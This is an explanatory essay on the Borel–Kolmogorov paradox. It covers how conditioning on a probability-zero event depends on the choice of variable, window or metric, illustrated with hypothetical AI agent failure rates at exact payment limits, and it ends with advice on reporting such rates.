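If the dollar rule had a tolerance of $10 instead of $100, the same calculation would give 64%. So the statistician can answer, but the answer depends on beliefs about how the match came to be reported, including the tolerances. The statement "X = Y" doesn't contain that information.

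Jacobs quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes's practical conclusion that "the only safe procedure is to pass to an explicitly defined limit". Borel made a similar request when he asked how anyone would measure longitude. But this advice doesn't specify which limit to choose. A tester who wanted to report a 90% failure rate at X = Y could follow it by openly stating a window based on the amount to the power −7. Readers could then see that the choice was strange, which is useful, but the advice wouldn't rule it out.

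### Whether the description should matter

Some defenders of Kolmogorov's method argue that the paradox is only apparent. No relabelling of the sphere that preserves probabilities turns the family of meridian circles into a family of parallel circles, so the cosine weights and the even weights are answers to different questions.

One version of this defence treats conditioning as a general method of inference. Someone assigns new probabilities to a small family of events, then uses the old conditional probabilities to extend them to all other events. Wacker, Bungert's co-author, offers a counterexample in which a number is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The small family consists of "the number is 0", "the number is not 0", and the certain and impossible events.

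1. The number has probability zero of being 0, so Kolmogorov's condition puts no constraint on conditional probabilities there. Wacker writes the free value as a constant C.
2. Now someone becomes certain that the number is 0. The new probability of "the number is 0" comes out as 1 only if C = 1.
3. The new probability of "the number isn't 0" comes out as 0 only if C = 0.

Wacker's conclusion that no consistent extension exists seems too strong, because the free value can differ between events. Assigning 1 to "the number is 0" and 0 to its opposite removes the contradiction. A weaker objection still holds, because the original distribution didn't supply those values and somebody had to choose them. The choice is obvious for a single point. But for a whole diagonal, if the family contains only "on the diagonal" and "off the diagonal", it's obvious only that all the weight must lie on the diagonal,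 not how it is spread along it.

Rescorla (2015), in *Some epistemological ramifications of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, also defends Kolmogorov, but he accepts that the way someone represents an event can rationally affect their degree of belief in it. He calls the paradox a Frege case, after the philosopher Gottlob Frege's example of someone who believes something about the evening star but not about the morning star, although both are Venus. On this view, a tester who thinks of a match as "difference 0" could reasonably expect a different failure rate from one who thinks of it as "ratio 1".

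Meehan and Zhang find this plausible for degrees of belief but much less so for physical probabilities. A projectile's chance of being fast shouldn't depend on how we describe the fact that its speed equals another projectile's. The same seems true of failure rates in deployment. If an agent meets 1,000 exact matches and fails on 600, its failure rate on them is 60% under either description.

Their own view has a different weakness. They think there is one true value and that the usual description leaves out the facts that determine it, but they admit they have no general account of those facts. Their one worked case is the random noise process, where counting level crossings and sampling at fixed times give different frequencies. When software creates the matches by rounding, the rounding is a good candidate for the missing fact. If a deployment never produces an exact match, it's hard to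 see what would make one value true.

Meehan and Zhang also think the paradox casts doubt on reasoning that scientists use all the time, but the threat seems smaller than they suggest. They cite a model of a gamma-ray camera in which the researchers assume that two scattering angles are independent, and infer that fixing one exactly doesn't change the distribution of the other. The null event here is one value of a single angle, and conditioning on that angle gives the researchers' answer. Bungert and Wacker explain that such cases are usually safe because the ambiguity arises when someone starts with a set of probability zero and then looks for a variable to describe it, not when they start with the variable.

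### Declaring a variable, coordinates or a metric

Several mathematicians have proposed rules that give exactly one answer once the user declares something in advance. The rules differ in what the user must declare.

Tjur's rule defines the failure rate at a value as the limit over all sets that shrink to that value. Under this rule, the rate at a single value can't be altered freely. The invoice agent's rate at exactly $5,000 has to be 25%, because the rates at nearby amounts are close to 25%. The rule requires a variable but doesn't determine which one to use. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* points out that a difference at 0 and a ratio at 1 both have such a limit, but the limits differ.

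Bungert and Wacker propose a rule for cases where nobody has supplied a variable. They weight each point of the null event by the density of the input distribution, measure length along the event (or area, if it is a surface), and rescale the total to 1. This gives the same result as windows of constant width, so the failure rate on the payment diagonal is 1/2.

They call this choice canonical because it depends only on the geometry of the space. But the geometry depends on the coordinates. Here is the same rule with payments and limits both recorded in log dollars:

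1. The change of scale multiplies the density by xy, which is x² on the diagonal.
2. A small step dx in the amount has a length proportional to dx/x on the log scale.
3. The weight on amount x is therefore x² · dx/x = x dx, and the failure rate is 2/3.

The rule also has a problem when the features have different units. Suppose an agent may pay an invoice without review only if the amount is below $5,000 and the message is shorter than 500 tokens. Amounts are uniformly distributed from 0 to $10,000, lengths are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1,000 tokens (treated as continuous), and the two are independent. The boundary of the permitted region has two edges. The agent fails on 10% of inputs on the edge where the amount is exactly $5,000, and on 50% of inputs on the edge where the length is exactly 500 tokens.

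If we plot amounts in units of $10,000 and lengths in thousands of tokens, the edges are equally long and the failure rate on the boundary is 30%. If we plot amounts in units of $1,000, the 500-token edge becomes ten times as long as the other, and the failure rate becomes (0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)/11, or 46%. If we declared a conditioning variable, changing the units of the inputs would not change the failure rate.

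Bungert and Wacker allow an exception when someone is explicitly interested in a particular variable. If an instrument measures a ratio, they accept the answer from conditioning on the ratio, which they justify by treating the ratio as one of the basic coordinates. That seems sensible, but it means that the right answer depends on what is measured, and the geometry is only a default.

In *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Trésor and Lukashchuk make the choice of geometry part of the model. The user declares a metric (a rule for the distance between two inputs) along with the input distribution. Their method then has three steps.

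1. Consider all distributions whose average squared distance from the null event is at most some small number.
2. Among these, choose the one that departs least from the input distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another).
3. Let the permitted distance shrink to zero.

The solution at step 2 multiplies the weight of each input by exp(−a·d²), where d is the input's distance from the null event and a grows as the permitted distance shrinks. This acts as a window with soft edges. If the factor is 0.37 for a payment $100 from its limit, it is 0.78 for one $50 away and 0.02 for one $200 away. Every input keeps some weight, and the calculation requires only a distance for each input.

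Trésor and Lukashchuk prove that the limit is unique for a given metric, and that it agrees with the ratio formula when the event has positive probability. For smooth null events in ordinary flat space, it agrees with Bungert and Wacker's rule. They credit Mosegaard and Tarantola with a 2002 version that used hard-edged windows of constant distance and presented the result as unambiguous. Mosegaard now calls conditional densities inadmissible. Trésor and Lukashchuk say that their own method still requires choosing a metric, and that this choice determines the answer.

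### Testing a metric

One advantage of a metric over a purely mathematical choice is that it can correspond to how an instrument works. Trésor and Lukashchuk illustrate this with a simulated object that can point in any direction. Its yaw is its heading in the horizontal plane, and its pitch is how far it points above or below that plane. One sensor measures the whole orientation with some noise. A second instrument keeps a trial only if the yaw is within a small tolerance of a target value.

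They ran one version in which the second instrument resembles a camera and its tolerance is an angle in space, and another in which it resembles an encoder on a vertical axle and its tolerance is a difference in the yaw reading. The two tolerances differ most when the object points steeply up or down, because a large change in yaw then hardly changes the direction it points.

An analyst treats the yaw as exactly equal to the target and calculates a 90% interval for the pitch. Over 2,000 trials at each noise level, the intervals were calibrated when the analyst's metric matched the second instrument and could be badly miscalibrated otherwise. Neither metric was right in both versions. The two analyses agreed when the sensor noise was small and differed more as it grew.

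The error can be large in the extreme case where the sensor is too noisy to provide any information. With the camera, all pitches from −90° to 90° are then equally likely, and the central 90% interval runs from −81° to 81°. With the encoder, the weights follow the cosine of the pitch, and the interval runs from about −64° to 64°. An analyst who used the encoder's 90% interval on camera data would be right only 71% of the time. An analyst who used the camera's 90% interval on encoder data would be right 99% of the time.

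The matching analyst was bound to do well because the simulation generated its data with the window that analyst assumed. The experiment still measures how much worse an analyst does with a mismatched window, but it doesn't show how to find the right metric when it is unknown.

Trésor and Lukashchuk used real measurements of magnetism in rocks. As a lava flow cools, it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. If a rock later acquires a second magnetisation, researchers may be able to narrow the original direction only to a great circle on the sphere of possible directions. The estimate of where the direction lies along that circle then depends on the metric, and specialists disagree about how measured directions scatter.

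The analysis fitted a distribution to some of the measurements at each of 11 sites and scored its predictions on others, for 76 predictions in all. It compared a flat metric, which treats latitude and longitude as coordinates on a plane, with two metrics that account for the curvature of the sphere. The curved metrics raised the log predictive density of the held-out measurements by an average of 0.023, which corresponds to about 2.3% more density.

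They won at 7 of the 11 sites, but fair coin tosses would produce at least 7 wins 27% of the time. The gain at the best site was 0.246, and the total over all 11 sites was about 11 × 0.023 = 0.253, so nearly all of the improvement came from one site. Trésor and Lukashchuk acknowledge that the dataset is too small for general conclusions. The test shows a way to compare metrics but gives little reason to prefer any of these.

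### Windows in software

Software can set the metric without the evaluator consciously choosing one. For example, when Jacobs changed the unit in his height program from metres to centimetres, its estimate changed from about 1.81 metres to about 170 centimetres. The correct answer is 1.7 metres.

The program should keep a run if the coin lands tails, or if it lands heads and the simulated measurement is exactly 2.0 metres. The tails runs alone have probability 1/2, so the ratio formula applies. The heads runs that meet the condition have total probability zero, so the measurement should have no effect on the average height.

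To see where 1.81 comes from, suppose the program accepts measurements in a window of width w metres around 2.0.

1. The density of the measurement at 2.0 is about 0.66 per metre, so a heads run survives with probability of about 0.66w if the window is narrow. A tails run always survives.
2. The average height is about 1.99 metres in the surviving heads runs and 1.70 metres in the tails runs.
3. The overall average is (0.66w × 1.99 + 1.70)/(0.66w + 1). This is 1.72 metres for a window of 10 centimetres and 1.702 metres for a window of 1 centimetre.

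Weighting by the density alone implicitly assumes a window one unit wide, so putting w = 1 into the formula gives 1.81. The assumed window is a metre wide in one version and a centimetre wide in the other.

Jacobs fixes this by making the programmer specify the width of an interval around the value in each condition. The program then weights each run by the probability of landing in that interval, which has no unit. For an exact condition, the width is a multiple of ε, a symbol for an infinitely small number. The software counts the factors of ε in each run's weight and ignores any run with more than the minimum. In the height program, the heads runs have one factor and the tails runs have none, so only the tails runs count and the answer is 1.7 metres, whichever unit the program uses.

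The relative widths of the windows can affect the result even when all of them are infinitely small. In another of Jacobs's programs, a coin toss determines whether to use a measurement of a person's height or weight. Every run then has one factor of ε, and making the weight window 1,000 times wider makes the runs that use it 1,000 times more likely to be kept. Likewise, at the two-edged boundary, windows of $10 and 1 token give a failure rate of 30%, while windows of $1 and 1 token give 46%. These rates stay the same however far the tester shrinks the two windows in each pair in proportion.

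Explicit widths also let a programmer change scale without changing the result. Jacobs considers two independent quantities, such as sound levels, with bell curves centred on 10 and 15 and standard deviations of 5. Given that they are equal, with a window of constant width, their common value averages 12.5. If the program compares their exponentials instead, without adjusting the window, that average falls to 0. To keep the original window, the programmer has to multiply its width by the exponential of the common value.

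Infinitely small probabilities don't resolve the paradox by themselves. Meehan and Zhang point out that in formal theories of such probabilities, the answer typically depends on a technical choice about how to add them up. Jacobs's method works because the programmer has supplied the window. He also thinks it's debatable whether to take the limit at all. If a device displays 45.88, one might reasonably treat the observation as the interval from 45.875 to 45.885 and model any measurement noise separately.

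Stein and Staton limit what the programmer can write. Their basic operation sets a random quantity to an observed value. For example, if a quantity has a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a measurement with a standard error of 5 gives 40, the updated curve is centred on 42 with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The operation that requires two random quantities to be equal is derived from this one, and in Stein and Staton's language for bell curves it sets the difference between the quantities to 0. The language cannot divide one random quantity by another, so nobody can write the ratio version by accident.

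A true-or-false comparison also has a different type from an exact condition, so the programmer can't use one in place of the other. Evaluation software could do the same by requiring a recorded quantity, a value and a width instead of accepting a filter such as "amount == limit". It would still need to support ratios, since some tolerances are percentages. Stein and Staton leave open how to combine exact conditions with general if–then branches, which cause the problem in the height program.

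### What to report

A tester will rarely be able to prove that one window is right. The practical alternative is to describe the choice well enough that someone else could repeat it or replace it. For a failure rate at an exact value, a report should state:

- **The conditioning variable**, with its unit and anything that the tester divided it by, such as the limit or the length of the activation vector.
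- **The window's shape and width.** If the window involves several features, it needs a width for each, such as $10 and 1 token.
- **The distribution of the rest of the input**, for instance the logs that the cases came from or the program that generated them.
- **Whether the tester set the value, selected cases near it or used a search.** For a search, the report should also describe the method and the problems it started from.
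- **The failure rate under a second reasonable window**, meaning one that a colleague with the same question might have chosen.

The second window often takes little extra work, because a tester who selects cases from a log can reuse the same log. The tester should choose this window before seeing the results; otherwise they could easily look for one that agrees with the first. Dollars and per cent are a natural pair for payments, as are projections and cosines for activation readings.

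Consider the claim "The agent fails half the time when a payment equals its limit." With invented counts that fit the payment example, a fuller version would be:

> The tester selected payments from a log of 200,000, in which amounts and limits were independent and spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. The conditioning variable was the payment minus the limit, in dollars, without normalisation. The agent failed on 1,990 of the 3,980 payments within $100 of the limit on either side (50%). It failed on 1,323 of the 1,990 payments within about 1% of the limit (66.5%).

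The sampling error is about 2 percentage points for each rate, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Since no amount or limit exceeds $10,000, every payment in the 1% window is also in the $100 window. The other 1,990 payments in the $100 window are mostly small, and the agent failed on only 667 of them (33.5%).

A gap this large is a reason to break the result down by payment size. Near the limit, the agent fails about 5% of the time on $500 payments and 95% of the time on $9,500 payments, so neither 50% nor 66.5% describes both. The choice of window hardly matters within a narrow range of sizes. For payments between $4,500 and $5,500, for example, the dollar window gives 50.0% and the percentage window gives 50.2%.
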